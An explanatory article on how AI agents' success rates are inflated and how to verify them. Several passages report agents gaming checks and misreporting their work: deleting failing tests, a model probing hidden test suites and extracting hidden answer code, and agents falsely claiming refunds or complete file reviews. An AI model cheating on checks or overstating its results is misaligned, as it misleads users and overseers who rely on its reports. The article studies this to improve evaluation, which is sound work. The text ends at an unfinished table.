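# How agent success rates get inflated, and how to tie them to independent evidence

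## What a success rate measures and how it can be inflated

The success rate of an AI agent is the share of its tasks that count as successes. Buyers use this rate to decide whether to trust an agent with real work, and developers tune and train agents to raise it. An agent here means a language model that reads a task, then repeatedly calls tools, such as a code editor or a search engine, and reads the results until it stops. An agent pipeline consists of one or more agents and the surrounding software, which together take in tasks and return finished work.

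A hypothetical software company passes its customers' bug reports to a pipeline of three agents. One edits the code, another writes tests for the edit, and the last runs the tests and closes the report if they pass. In one week 100 reports come in and the pipeline closes 68 of them, so the company's dashboard shows a success rate of 68%.

The numerator of that rate is the number of tasks counted as successes (68), and the denominator is the number of tasks counted at all (100). A run is one attempt at one task, and the verifier is whatever decides that a run counts as a success. Here the verifier is a set of tests plus the agent that runs them. Elsewhere it may be a fixed rule, a second model or a person. The 68% is also a closure rate, because it is the share of tickets marked as finished. A true success means that the customer's bug is gone, whatever the ticket's status, and nobody at the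 company has checked whether the bugs are gone.

Every input to the 68% came from the pipeline itself. Independent evidence is evidence of success that the agent cannot write, alter or select. The company could get some by asking customers whether the bug is gone, as long as someone outside the pipeline picks the customers. It could also run held-out tests, which check the same task as the visible tests the agent works with but are never shown to the agent. Each run is managed by a harness, the software that gives the agent its task and tools, runs it and collects the result for scoring. The run is recorded in a transcript, which contains everything the agent wrote and did.

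### From the true rate to the measured one

Four quantities tie the dashboard figure to the truth. Call the true rate p: the share of tasks on which the pipeline really met the goal. Let s be the share of true successes that the verifier accepts, and f the share of failures that it accepts. Out of N tasks, p·N are true successes, and the verifier passes s of those. The other (1 − p)·N are failures, and it passes f of those. Add the two groups, divide by N, and the measured rate m is

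m = p·s + (1 − p)·f

A failure that gets through is a false pass: a run that counts as a success although it missed the goal, whatever the cause.

Suppose the pipeline truly fixed 40 of the 100 bugs, and the verifier accepts 95% of true fixes. That gives 38 passes. How many of the other 60 tickets pass depends only on f.

| Share of failures accepted (f) | True fixes accepted | False passes | Measured rate (m) | False passes as a share of all passes |
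|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 38 | 0 | 38% | 0% |
| 10% | 38 | 6 | 44% | 14% |
| 30% | 38 | 18 | 56% | 32% |
| 50% | 38 | 30 | 68% | 44% |

The success rate rises 24 points from the 10% row to the bottom row, though the pipeline fixes no more bugs. The company's 68% fits the bottom row, but it fits equally well a pipeline that truly fixes about 68 bugs in 100 under a verifier with f at 10%. The two cases look the same on the dashboard because m alone does not determine p.

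The formula can also be written as m = f + p·(s − f), which shows how closely the measured rate tracks improvement. With s at 95%, a real gain of 10 points in p raises the measured rate by 8.5 points if f is 10%, but by only 4.5 points if f is 50%. If a verifier accepted failures as often as successes, the measured rate would not change with the quality of the work. Verifier errors can also make the measured rate too low. A pipeline that succeeds on 80% of tasks has a measured rate of 73% under a strict verifier with s at 90% and f at 5%.

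The values of s and f depend on the work the pipeline produces as well as on the verifier. Suppose a company checks 200 finished tickets by hand, finds that f is 10%, and trusts the dashboard from then on. The 10% describes only the failures that the pipeline produced at that time. If the company then tunes the pipeline to close more tickets, the tuning removes failures that the tests catch and leaves alone, or multiplies, failures that they miss. So f can rise even if the tests stay the same. Economists and social scientists described this kind of problem fifty years ago.

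### Goodhart, Campbell and Strathern

In 1971 the British monetary authorities changed how they managed money and credit. The economist Charles Goodhart described the experience that followed as "troublesome and at times unhappy" in *Problems of Monetary Management*, a paper he gave at a Reserve Bank of Australia conference in Sydney in 1975 (reprinted as Goodhart, 1984). The oil shock and the inflation of 1973–74 would have weakened some of the old statistical relationships anyway, but Goodhart was struck that the breakdowns looked worst for the quantities the authorities had chosen as targets. This led him to remark, as a throwaway joke, that any observed statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it ...".

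The American psychologist Donald Campbell came to a similar law from the evaluation of social programmes. Campbell (1979) argued in *Assessing the impact of planned social change* that the more officials rely on a number to make decisions, the greater the pressure to corrupt it and the more it distorts the work it is meant to monitor. One of his examples is the police clearance rate, the proportion of crimes solved, which is a form of closure rate. Departments under pressure reduced the denominator by not recording complaints, or by recording them only after solving the case. This was hard to check because there was no independent record of the complaints. Plea bargaining inflated the numerator, because a burglar caught in the act could get a lighter sentence by confessing to other unsolved burglaries, probably including some he had not committed.

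The best-known wording, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure", comes from the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern's essay *'Improving ratings'* (1997), about the audit of British universities. *Robustness to fundamental uncertainty in AGI alignment* (2018) also credits her with this version and pairs it with a story from colonial Hanoi, where the authorities paid a bounty for rat tails, and rat catchers cut off the tails and let the rats go to breed. Strathern's sentence is the easiest of the three to remember but the least exact, since it reads as if a measure either works or does not. Campbell's version is a matter of degree, which suits agents better because how far a success rate drifts from the truth depends on how hard anyone, or any training process, tries to raise it.

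### Four mechanisms

*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four mechanisms that the law groups together. In its model, a regulator cares about a goal G but can act only on a proxy M, so the regulator keeps whatever scores above some threshold on M.

Noise alone is enough to cause regressional Goodhart. If M equals G plus random error, the cases with the highest M have, on average, both a high G and a positive error. If G and the error are both normally distributed around zero with equal spread, a case that scores 2 on M has an expected G of 1. A company that tries twenty versions of its pipeline on one small test set and keeps the top scorer will usually see the success rate drop on the next batch. Manheim and Garrabrant call this effect unavoidable for any inexact measure, but *Embedded Agency* (2019) rates it the easiest form of Goodhart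 to overcome, because anyone who knows the size of the error can adjust for it.

In extremal Goodhart, the proxy tracks the goal within the range where people have observed both, but not outside it. Someone may have fitted a straight line to a curve, or conditions may change, as when the wind exceeds what a gauge can register. Among ordinary customer-support conversations, the short ones may well be better handled, but a pipeline tuned for the shortest conversations possible ends them before the customer has explained the problem. This failure is harder to predict than noise because behaviour can change sharply as optimisation gets stronger.

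Causal Goodhart comes from the regulator's intervention. For example, because solved problems lead to closed tickets, an operator adds a rule that closes any ticket after three days without a reply. Closures go up, but the problems remain. Manheim and Garrabrant give the example of a teacher who changes students' grades, which doesn't improve learning and makes the grades useless as a measure of it.

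Adversarial Goodhart requires a second party with goals of its own. For example, an agent trained to make tests pass deletes the test that fails. The Hanoi bounty is another example, as is the better-known (and possibly legendary) story of people in colonial India breeding cobras to collect a reward for dead ones. The incentive aligns the other party's goal with the measure, and that party then finds an easier way to move the measure than the one the regulator intended.

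*Some Comments on "Goodhart Taxonomy"* objects that the scheme's "adversarial" category covers too much to be useful, and that "regressional" does not feel like what the original law was about. The second objection is historically fair, because Goodhart was talking about control, while regressional error appears whenever someone picks a winner on a noisy score. But the category is still useful because a person reading a success rate has to allow for luck as well as manipulation.

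El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, distinguish a weak form of Goodhart's law, in which over-optimising a measure is useless for the goal, from a strong form, in which it is harmful. They prove that which form occurs depends on the tail of the distribution of the gap between goal and measure, meaning how often very large discrepancies occur. Long tails favour the strong form. In a bug-fixing pipeline, for example, an occasional run might get its tests to pass by disabling a security check. That run would count as one success, though it could do more harm than a hundred genuine fixes do good.

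### The eight-minute ambulance

English ambulance services offer a precedent with unusually good data. From 1996, they had a target of reaching 75% of category A (immediately life-threatening) calls within eight minutes. For years, little depended on meeting it. Then the government made it a key target in its published "star ratings", which gave each ambulance trust (the public body that runs the service in an area) zero to three stars. Chief executives of trusts with zero stars risked losing their jobs.

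*What's Measured Is What Matters* (Bevan and Hood, 2006) reports that some trusts managed only 40% in 1999–2000. By the end of 2002–03, the first year the target counted as a key target, the worst trust was at nearly 70%. Much of the data behind the ratings came from the organisations being rated and was not systematically audited.

When the health inspectorate looked, it found that about a third of trusts had "corrected" response times to bring them under eight minutes. If times are recorded accurately, a plot of the number of calls against response time shows a ragged decline on either side of eight minutes. Some trusts' plots showed a spike at exactly eight and a gap just after. Bevan and Hamblin (2009) describe the inspectors' test in *Hitting and missing targets by ambulance services for emergency calls*. Where the curve had a visible break, the inspectors fitted a regression to the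 calls answered between 7:01 and 8:00 minutes and used it to predict how many should fall between 8:01 and 9:00. In most of the cases they judged significant, the actual number was outside the 95% prediction interval.

The denominator was also unreliable, because each trust decided for itself which calls were life-threatening (category A). The category A share of emergency calls ranged from under 10% to over 50% across trusts. Staff at many trusts alleged that control rooms put a call in category A if an ambulance could reach it in time and in a lower category if not. The inspectors found hard evidence of this only once.

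The available figures suggest that most of the improvement was real. Bevan and Hamblin give the inspectorate's estimate that the most dramatic corrections were worth at most 6%, against gains of up to 20% since 1999. The number of trusts that met the target rose from 3 in 2000–01 to 26 of 31 in 2004–05. Wales and Scotland had similar targets without the public ranking, and both stayed below 60% in the mid-2000s. However, the 6% covers only the altered clock times, not whatever classification may have contributed. The gains also did not extend to less urgent calls, which had no eight-minute target in the ratings. For those calls, exactly one trust reached 75% in eight minutes in every year of the period.

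In its summary of Gwyn Bevan's work, LSE, the London university where he did this research, lists ambulance response times among the measures that gaming cannot easily distort. That description is generous, given that a third of trusts altered the times, but it is more defensible if the alterations made a difference of 6% or less.

Bevan and Hood report that hospital emergency departments officially dealt with 96% of patients within four hours in 2004–05, but in a survey of patients the share was 77%. The 19-point gap is not all inflation, because people misremember waits. The survey is still a useful outside check, because hospital trusts could not change its results by editing their own records.

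### How a rate rises while the work stays the same

Counting failures as successes, changing what is counted, and selecting among attempts explain the inflated success rates in the cases so far, and most of the inflation seen with agents.

Counting failures as successes raises f. This happens when someone changes a late ambulance's recorded time so that it counts as on time, when a test suite is so weak that a broken fix passes, or when a model grades a confident summary without opening the file.

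Changing what is counted alters the numerator or the denominator, and it can inflate the rate even if every verdict is correct. The pipeline described earlier had 44 passes in 100 tickets. If it labels 20 of the bugs it failed to fix "cannot reproduce" and drops them from the count, its rate rises to 44 in 80, or 55%. The true rate also rises, from 40% of all 100 tickets to 50% of the remaining 80, so an auditor who rechecks only those 80 will confirm an improvement that never took place. The unrecorded complaints in Campbell's police departments had the same effect.

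Selecting among attempts means running a task several times and reporting the attempt that passed. Ambulance dispatchers did something similar. Public Finance's *Flawed targets and the ambulance service* reports that call handlers often sent several vehicles to one emergency to be sure of meeting the eight-minute target, and that one vehicle in four was stood down before it arrived. Patients did get help sooner, but the response time did not account for the extra vehicles. With agents, each new attempt at a task the pipeline cannot do is also another chance for a false pass.

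A success rate can be inflated without anyone intending it. One ambulance trust in the inspectors' data had a spike at every whole minute because its recording system was so poor that staff recorded many times to the nearest minute. Some of that rounding would have moved late calls within the target time without anyone cheating. Bevan and Hood describe improper changes to hospital waiting lists that ranged from apparently deliberate manipulation to junior staff following an established but incorrect procedure. An agent may likewise submit a wrong fix after an honest attempt, and a thin test suite will pass it. Whether the agent meant to deceive can matter a great deal when deciding what to do with it, but it doesn't affect the rate, because f counts all accepted failures, whatever their cause.

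### False passes and gamed passes

Researchers use the term reward hacking for a system that scores well on a measure without doing what the measure stands for. The term conflates two properties of a run that should be kept separate. A false pass is a run that counts as a success although the agent missed the goal. A gamed pass is a run that counts as a success but was achieved in a way that the task's rules or purpose exclude, whether or not the result is right.

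If an agent makes a program return the expected test outputs without working code, the pass is both false and gamed. If an agent makes an honest but incorrect fix that passes weak tests, the pass is false but not gamed. An agent that finds and copies the published solution to a known bug may well fix the bug, in which case the pass is gamed but true.

The copied fix solves the customer's bug, but it is no evidence that the agent can repair next month's bugs, which have no published solution. Suppose 10 of the 40 true fixes in the example were copies. The agent still met the goal in 40% of the tasks, but it has shown that it can do only 30% of them on its own. It may or may not have been able to do the 10 copied tasks unaided.

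Showing that an agent met a goal takes different evidence from showing that it can do the task itself. An evaluator can confirm that the goal was met by running held-out tests on the finished work or asking the customer, regardless of how the agent produced it. To judge the agent's ability, the evaluator has to either read the transcript and control what the agent could look up, or set tasks whose answers are not already available.

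Campbell described a dispute over this problem in Texarkana, where private contractors taught struggling pupils and were paid according to the pupils' gains on an achievement test. An outside evaluator found that the contractors had been teaching the answers to specific questions on the final test, so the pupils' correct answers showed little about what they had learned. The contractors replied that the agreed goal had been a higher score on that one test.

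## Deciding what counts before the run

The Texarkana contractors could defend their teaching because, as they saw it, the agreed goal was a score on one test. Someone who measures an agent pipeline can avoid that dispute by writing down what counts as success before the first run. After the run, the evaluator can see how each unsettled part of the definition would change the success rate, and even an honest evaluator will find it hard to ignore which choice looks better.

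### Unit, end state and window

The first choice is which unit to count, because all the later rules apply to it. The unit can be the attempt, the task or the customer, and the same runs give different success rates for each. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, a results page from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, includes tasks that take a human expert between 90 minutes and three hours. An agent built on OpenAI's GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third of these tasks, always failed on about a third and had mixed results on the rest. If attempts at the mixed tasks succeed half the time, about 50% of all attempts succeed, while about 67% of tasks succeed at least once, given enough attempts, and about 33% succeed every time.

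Counting attempts suits a pipeline that gets one try at each ticket. Counting tasks solved at least once makes sense only if someone can tell which attempt succeeded. The number of attempts must also stay fixed, because extra attempts alone raise this rate. Counting customers suits support work. If a customer writes three times about one problem, and the pipeline closes the first two conversations before a person solves the problem in the third, the pipeline's success rate is 67% by conversation and zero by customer.

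The pipeline should not be able to split the unit being counted into smaller ones. METR treats a task as a coherent piece of work that nobody can trivially divide, so 1,000 one-hour maths problems count as a one-hour task done 1,000 times. A pipeline that splits a bug report into five subtasks and completes four scores 80% by subtask, even though the bug isn't fixed.

Evaluators should define success as the actual outcome (the customer's bug is gone) rather than the ticket's status, preferably in a form that an outsider can confirm. Checking the outcome takes more work than reading a status field, so evaluators favour tasks that software can score. METR mostly uses such tasks, and it reports that agents do substantially worse when it scores their work as a whole instead. In November 2026 METR published new measurements in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment,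 Shetty and colleagues, 2026). According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), one task asked models to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff found none of the designs useful. An automatic check is still the practical choice for comparing versions of a pipeline every day, as long as the company labels the result "tests passed" and not "bugs fixed".

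The company also needs to decide when to check the end state. Suppose customers of the software company reopen 2 of its 68 closed tickets within a week and 6 within 30 days. The number of lasting closures is then 66 after a week and 62 after 30 days. A longer window catches fixes that break later, but it delays feedback to developers and picks up new problems unrelated to the fix. The company should follow every ticket for the same time from its arrival and count those still open at the end as failures. Dividing this week's closures by this week's arrivals mixes two groups of tickets. If 50 arrive and the pipeline closes 60 because it is clearing a backlog, the rate is 120%.

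### A fixed list of tasks

The evaluator freezes the list of tasks, along with each task's wording, tests and time limit, before the agent sees any task. METR first adjusts its harness on a small development set, then runs a separate, larger test set. Tuning a harness on the tasks that produce the final rate partly fits it to lucky results.

A live pipeline has no such list, but the company can set an intake rule in advance instead, such as counting every bug report that arrives between two dates. If the rule depends on a category, someone outside the pipeline should categorize each case before the pipeline starts work on it. Otherwise the pipeline can exclude hard cases by putting them in a different category, as English ambulance control rooms allegedly did with calls they could not reach in time.

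A fixed task list gradually stops resembling real work as that work changes. The list should be replaced at the start of the next period, because changing it halfway through would let someone remove the failures. The same concern applies to leaving out whole evaluations. METR publishes a result only when it is confident in its estimate, and it warns readers not to treat its page as a complete record of the most capable models. A company that measures ten pipelines and publishes seven should give a similar warning.

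### Runs that end in other ways

Many runs end without a clear pass or fail. The table sorts the company's 100 tickets by how they ended and gives a default rule for each outcome.

| How the run ended | Tickets | Default rule |
|---|---|---|
| Closed within the rules, not reopened in 30 days | 58 | Success |
| Closed, then reopened | 6 | Failure |
| Closed after the agent broke a rule | 4 | Failure, with a separate count |
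| Tests failed | 12 | Failure |
| Handed over to a person | 9 | Failure, with a separate count |
| Timed out | 6 | Failure |
| Refused | 3 | Failure, if the request was legitimate |
| Crashed | 2 | Failure, unless the cause lay outside the pipeline |

These rules give 58 successes in 100, or 58%. If the company drops the hand-overs, timeouts, refusals and crashes from the same run, and counts every closed ticket as a success, it gets 68 in 80, or 85%.

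A timeout counts as a failure because the user gets nothing. The limit should match what a real user would allow. METR checks after its runs whether the model's token budget was large enough (tokens are the units of text a model reads and writes). If the limit is too tight, the evaluator should raise it for every task, because rerunning only the timed-out tasks can add successes but can't remove any.

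Legitimate requests and requests that the pipeline ought to refuse belong on separate lists, because a refusal is a failure on the first list and a success on the second. If both were combined into one rate, correct refusals of dangerous requests could offset needless refusals of ordinary ones.

Whether a hand-over to a person counts as a success depends on what the buyer is paying for. In March 2026 Intercom, which sells a customer-support agent called Fin, announced that it would charge for "outcomes" instead of resolutions. Intercom's *From resolutions to outcomes* (2026) defines outcomes to include cases where Fin gathers information, takes some action and then passes the conversation to a person, if Intercom's customer configured it to do so. This can be reasonable. If company policy requires a person to approve every disputed payment, for example, the agent is right to hand those cases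 over. But hand-overs still take staff time, so a single rate that combines them with full resolutions hides how much work is left for people. Counting them separately avoids this and also lets readers distinguish a planned hand-over from an agent giving up.

When an agent gets an unreported second attempt, it is usually after a crash. METR restarts runs when its infrastructure breaks, which is reasonable if the agent didn't cause the problem. But if a pipeline crashes because it filled the machine's memory, that should count as a failure. Whoever approves restarts should not know how the run was going, or failing runs will be restarted more often than successful ones.

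### How Fin's resolution rate rose from 33% to 50%

Fin's resolution rate shows how far the denominator alone can move a figure. Intercom multiplies two rates to get a third:

automation rate = involvement rate × resolution rate

The involvement rate is the share of all conversations that involved Fin, and the resolution rate is the share of those conversations that Fin resolved. Multiplying the two gives the automation rate, which is the share of all conversations that Fin resolved. In summer 2026 Intercom narrowed the meaning of "involved". Sher's *Update to Fin performance metrics* illustrates the change with a company that had 1,000 conversations in a month, of which Fin was active in 750, had the opportunity to answer in 500 and resolved 250.

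| | Old definition | New definition |
|---|---|---|
| Involvement rate | 750 / 1,000 = 75% | 500 / 1,000 = 50% |
| Resolution rate | 250 / 750 = 33% | 250 / 500 = 50% |
| Automation rate | 250 / 1,000 = 25% | 250 / 1,000 = 25% |

Intercom says it removed the 250 conversations because they distorted the first two rates, which made it harder for customers to see how well Fin performs and what to improve. Some clearly provide no evidence of Fin's ability, such as those where a customer writes "Hi" and never asks a question. In others, the company using Fin had told it to escalate a topic, a workflow started before Fin could reply, a colleague stepped in, or Fin had reached a usage limit. Intercom did not change what counts as a resolution, the number of resolutions or the bill, and it now shows customers why Fin could not answer.

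The reason is sound for someone who wants to improve Fin's answers. A manager planning how many support staff to hire needs the 25%, because people still have to deal with most of the other conversations. The new resolution rate is also easier to raise without improving Fin's work. Suppose 100 of the 500 conversations are about billing disputes, and Fin resolves only 10 of them. If the company tells Fin to pass every billing dispute to a person, Fin resolves 240 of the remaining 400 conversations. Its resolution rate rises from 50% to 60%, though it solves ten fewer problems. Under the old definition, the resolution rate would fall from 33% to 32%. The automation rate would fall from 25% to 24% under either definition.

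When an agent takes part in nearly every conversation, its resolution rate for those conversations is close to its rate for all conversations. Fin's *Sunday Edition #15* (2026) reports that by the end of November 2025 Fin was involved in 97% of the conversations in Intercom's own customer support and resolved 83% of those, or 81% of all conversations. A buyer comparing two vendors cannot assume such high involvement and should ask each what share of all conversations its agent resolves.

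### Three time horizons from the same runs

In the disputed Fin conversations, the agent never got to answer. Runs in which the agent broke the rules are harder to classify, because the agent did produce a result. In June 2026, METR (2026) published an evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol whose outcome depended on how such runs were treated.

METR's measure is the 50% time horizon. For most tasks, METR first pays skilled professionals to do the task and records how long they take. It then runs the agent on the same tasks and fits a curve to its chance of success. If t is the human time for a task, the curve has the form

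chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

where b sets how steeply the chance falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h the chance is exactly one half, so h is the time horizon. It is a measure of difficulty in human working time, and the agent itself usually finishes faster.

METR defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment, or using strategies the task disallows, to score better. GPT-5.6 Sol hid exploits in intermediate submissions to reveal information about a hidden test suite, and on another task it extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer. METR detected cheating more often than with any other public model it had evaluated on the same type of harness. The three ways to treat those runs gave these results:

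| Treatment of cheating runs | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures | about 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | over 270 hours | not given |

The largest estimate is more than 20 times the smallest, and METR does not regard any of them as a robust measurement. Its tasks are also too short to support the two highest estimates, since only five of the 228 are designed to take 16 hours or more, according to The Decoder. METR judged that the model was not far ahead of others, but based this on benchmark scores that OpenAI shared and on the long-term trend.

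Discarding the cheating runs, so that they count as neither successes nor failures, would be neutral if cheating were equally common on all tasks and had nothing to do with how the honest work was going. A task disappears from the data only when every run of it involved cheating, and METR lost several informative long tasks this way. With so little data on long tasks, the curve is fitted mostly to shorter ones, and the upper limit of the interval is more than five years of full-time work.

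Suppose an agent gets one attempt at each of 50 short and 50 long tasks. It never cheats on the short tasks and solves 40 of them. On the long tasks it cheats in 30 runs and solves 10 of the other 20. The success rate is 50% if cheating counts as failure and 80% if it counts as success. Discarding the cheating runs leaves 50 successes in 70 runs, or 71%. Part of the rise from 50% to 71% comes from the change in the mix of tasks, because long tasks fall from half of the runs to 20 in 70. An evaluator can correct for this by giving short and long tasks equal weight, which lowers the rate to (80% + 50%) / 2 = 65%. The rate is still 15 points too high because the cheating runs are still left out.

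The other 15 points depend on the corrected rate's assumption that the agent would have honestly solved half of the 30 cheated tasks, as it did with the other 20 long tasks. But if it cheats when it is stuck, those 30 are the ones it was least able to do. The data don't show how many of them it would have solved honestly. If the evaluator has caught all the cheating, the agent's honest rate is between 50% (none of the 30 solved) and 80% (all of them solved), so both rates are worth publishing together.

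Before it tested this model, METR already had a standard rule of counting cheating as failure. This suits a buyer, who wants work done within the rules, but it suits a safety assessor less well, because an agent that cheats on a task it could have done honestly will look less capable than it is. The assessor should therefore also publish the upper figure, or rerun the tasks after closing the loophole. Setting the rule early removes the suspicion that METR picked the 11.3-hour figure after seeing all three, though it doesn't make that figure accurate.

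Leaving out failures can also bias estimates of how long tasks take people. METR usually bases a task's human time on successful attempts alone. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that accounting for people's failed attempts raises the models' time horizons by 28–47%. That would make sense if people tend to fail on tasks that would have taken them longer, because successful attempts alone would then understate how long hard tasks take. The horizons' doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation of the analysis. This is one pseudonymous author's work, with code written mostly by AI, but it suggests that a flawed rule, if applied consistently, distorts a trend less than it distorts the absolute values.

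### Borrowing the intention-to-treat rule

Medical researchers face the same problem when patients drop out of trials. Suppose doctors assign 100 patients to a new drug. Side effects make 30 of them stop taking it, and 3 of those 30 recover anyway. Of the 70 who continue, 35 recover. The recovery rate is 50% among patients who finished the treatment but 38% among all those assigned to it. If 40% of a comparison group recovers without the drug, the drug looks useful only when the dropouts are excluded. Under the intention-to-treat rule, researchers count every patient in the group to which the trial assigned them, so they would use the 38% figure.

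The equivalent rule for an agent pipeline is to keep every assigned task in the denominator. Suppose two hypothetical pipelines receive the same 100 tickets. Pipeline A attempts all of them and fixes 45. Pipeline B hands the 40 hardest to people and fixes 36 of the other 60. B fixed 60% of the tickets it attempted but only 36% of all the tickets, compared with 45% for A.

The analogy is imperfect because the rule in a trial protects a comparison between groups made similar by random assignment, and a company with one pipeline has no comparison group. Following the rule also measures how the pipeline performs on the work it is given, which may differ from what it can do under ideal conditions. A company that plans to send B only easy tickets has good reason to want the 60% figure, but someone should identify the easy tickets before B sees them, rather than defining "easy" as whatever B attempted.

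The rule distorts success rates most when tasks are broken. A task is broken if a correct solution cannot pass, for example because the tests contain an error. If 10 of 100 tasks are broken and a pipeline solves 60 of the sound ones, its rate is 60%, although it solved 67% of the sound tasks. The rule can even favor the wrong agent, because another pipeline that solves the same 60 and games all 10 broken tasks gets 70% if nobody notices.

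Broken tasks are common enough to matter. When METR (2026) enlarged its suite from 170 to 228 tasks in January 2026, it added 73 tasks, removed 15 and updated 53, redefining 40 of those. The removed and redefined tasks made up about a third of the old suite. Most of the changes dealt with confusing descriptions, scoring errors or tasks that were easy to reward-hack.

An evaluator should be able to remove a broken task, but only under conditions set before the run. The evidence that a task is broken should come from the task itself, such as a known correct solution that fails the tests. The task should be removed for every pipeline, and whoever makes the decision should not know which pipelines passed it. The evaluator should inspect passed tasks as carefully as failed ones. People complain about tests that reject good work but rarely about tests that accept bad work, so checking only the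 tasks people complain about removes failures and leaves false passes in place. Publishing the success rates before and after removal, such as 60 in 100 and 60 in 90, lets readers see how much the removals matter.

### The minimum to report

A reader can recalculate a success rate under a different definition only if the report contains the parts. The minimum is short:

- The counts behind every rate, starting with the number of tasks assigned. "58 of 100 bug reports" also shows how small the sample is, which "58%" does not.
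- The end state and the observation window, in words specific enough for an outsider to apply.
- Every exclusion, with its reason, the number of tasks it removed and whether the rule existed before the run. Timeouts, refusals, hand-overs, crashes and rule-breaking runs each get their own count, even if they all count as failures.
- The number of attempts per task, including restarts, and how the evaluator chose the attempt that counted.
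- Who or what verified the results, and who could influence publication. METR disclosed that OpenAI had to approve its post on GPT-5.6 Sol, and added that the review led to no changes in its conclusions.
- Any change of definition, with its date, and the old series continued alongside the new one.

Without the last item, readers can mistake a change in definition for an improvement in the agent. Intercom reported in March 2026 that Fin's average resolution rate across customers was 67%, months before it narrowed the denominator. A higher average under the new definition would not by itself show that Fin had improved.

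METR shows its current and original time-horizon series on the same page, with a dated log that includes a modelling mistake it corrected in March 2026. Intercom keeps its old metrics in custom reports, where they cover Fin's full history, but it planned to remove the option of switching back to them from its standard dashboards on 3 August 2026. Its new rates go back only to October 2025, so a customer comparing July 2026 with July 2025 has to use the old definition.

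## Replacing the agent's own report with outside evidence

Even after success is defined, someone or something has to check whether each run met the definition. Most agents end a run with a message that the task is complete, and the easiest way to count successes is to count those messages. This requires no tests, access to other systems or staff time. It is also the weakest method, because the agent is verifying its own work.

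In the formula for the measured rate, f becomes the share of failures that the agent reports as successes. Suppose a pipeline succeeds on 40% of its tasks, reports all of those successes, and also reports 45% of its failures as successes. The measured rate is 40% + 0.45 × 60% = 67%. A pipeline that reports success after every run has a measured rate of 100%, regardless of how many tasks it completed.

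### How often agents report failures as successes

The 45% in that example is the share of failed airline customer service runs in which agents claimed success, as reported in *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026). The paper examined 9,876 simulated conversations from tau2-bench, a public benchmark that compares the final state of a database with the state the task required. In one of the paper's examples, an agent tells a customer it has refunded $686, but the database has no record of a refund. Agents also claimed success in about 48% of failed retail runs. The share of failed runs with a claimed success ranged by model from 13% for GPT-5.2 to 79% for Qwen3-Max-Thinking.

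In telecom tasks the share was only 3%. The simulated customer in those tasks can check the system independently, which may discourage false claims. But this is one domain with 15 such cases, and its tasks differ in other ways too. Advani sorted the closing messages by word patterns, which left a fifth of the failures ambiguous. In a hand check of 200 failures, the labels matched a person's 91.5% of the time.

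These are shares of failures, and the agents succeeded in 82% of all conversations. If they reported every real success, about 7% of their claims of success were false. On harder work, where they succeeded 30% of the time, about 45% of their claims would be false if they claimed success in the same share of failures. A buyer who tries an agent on easy tasks can therefore trust its reports too much on harder ones.

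Agents can also overstate how much work they did. Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, had 12 models review sets of files, such as the code of a billing service, and used the record of tool calls to see which files each agent had read. A file counted as read if the agent had seen a single line unique to it. Even so, agents left at least one file unread in 67.9% of 1,140 runs. In 52.8% of these incomplete reviews, the agent explicitly claimed the review was complete, and in another 27.5% it did not mention the gap.

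The researchers had planted defects in the files. Agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed 58% of the defects, compared with 32% for agents that had read something from every file. Agents that admitted their review was incomplete missed even more, 77%, but anyone reading their reports would know to look again.

In another experiment, which is directly relevant to pipelines, Smyth and colleagues required agents to delegate parts of the review to subagents. More reviews then covered every file, but between 83% and 100% of the reviews that were still incomplete, depending on the model, did not disclose the gap. All these rates come from five scenarios that the researchers made demanding because simpler ones did not reliably produce false claims, so the rates should not be applied to agent work in general.

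*CausalGame* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) had 30 models design drones for a simulated mission. An agent tests small batches, submits a final design and wins if enough of 1,000 drones survive. In 39 sessions, the agent declared success although its design scored clearly below the threshold. One agent, built on GLM-4.7, declared its mission complete before the result was known, but only 50.1% of its drones survived, and the threshold was 75%. Several models made this error, but the 39 cases don't show that it is common, because the study's design implies roughly 2,500 sessions.

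A much smaller study, by a developer working alone, compared a browser agent's reports with the final state of the web page. The developer ran two models on four tasks, for a total of 160 runs. In 91 runs the agent failed but reported success, and in 5 more it ran out of steps without reaching a conclusion. It never reported that it had failed. Nobody has repeated the study, and its results depend heavily on the task. Both models always logged in successfully and almost always failed a counting task. In a separate test, the developer cut off the login session halfway through, and one of the models reported the problem in 18 of 20 runs. Agents may be better at reporting failures that interrupt them than failures they have to notice for themselves.

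METR reached a more serious conclusion in its Frontier Risk Report after examining the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), agents facing hard tasks routinely took deceptive or overreaching actions to complete the task or appear to have completed it. Smyth and colleagues cite METR for cases where agents fabricated accomplishments or presented them misleadingly.

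METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* lists 44 cases. In 25 of them, the agent acted deceptively and knowingly went beyond its permitted scope. In five, the agent took steps that could have fooled a user even on closer review. The list can't be used to estimate how often agents behave this way, because METR included only the most interesting of more than 100 cheating solutions from its own evaluations. Also, 21 of the cases come from Anthropic's published reports on its models, so a company that discloses more will appear more often.

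Agents can misjudge their own work, so a false report isn't necessarily a lie. In Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026), *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, some agents predicted a 77% success rate but succeeded only 22% of the time. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (2025) also found that models were systematically overconfident, although they were better than chance at predicting which tasks they could do. Claude models grew more overconfident during multi-step tasks.

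Agents also sometimes succeed without reporting it. *Done, But Not Sure* (2026) tested agents that act in physical environments. One model reached the goal in 399 episodes but never reported it in 201 of them, so counting its claims would have missed about half of its successes.

### Ranking evidence by how much the agent controls

An evaluator can rank evidence by how easily an agent could produce it without doing the task. The table uses a refund as the example.

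| Evidence | What the agent controls | Example |
|---|---|---|
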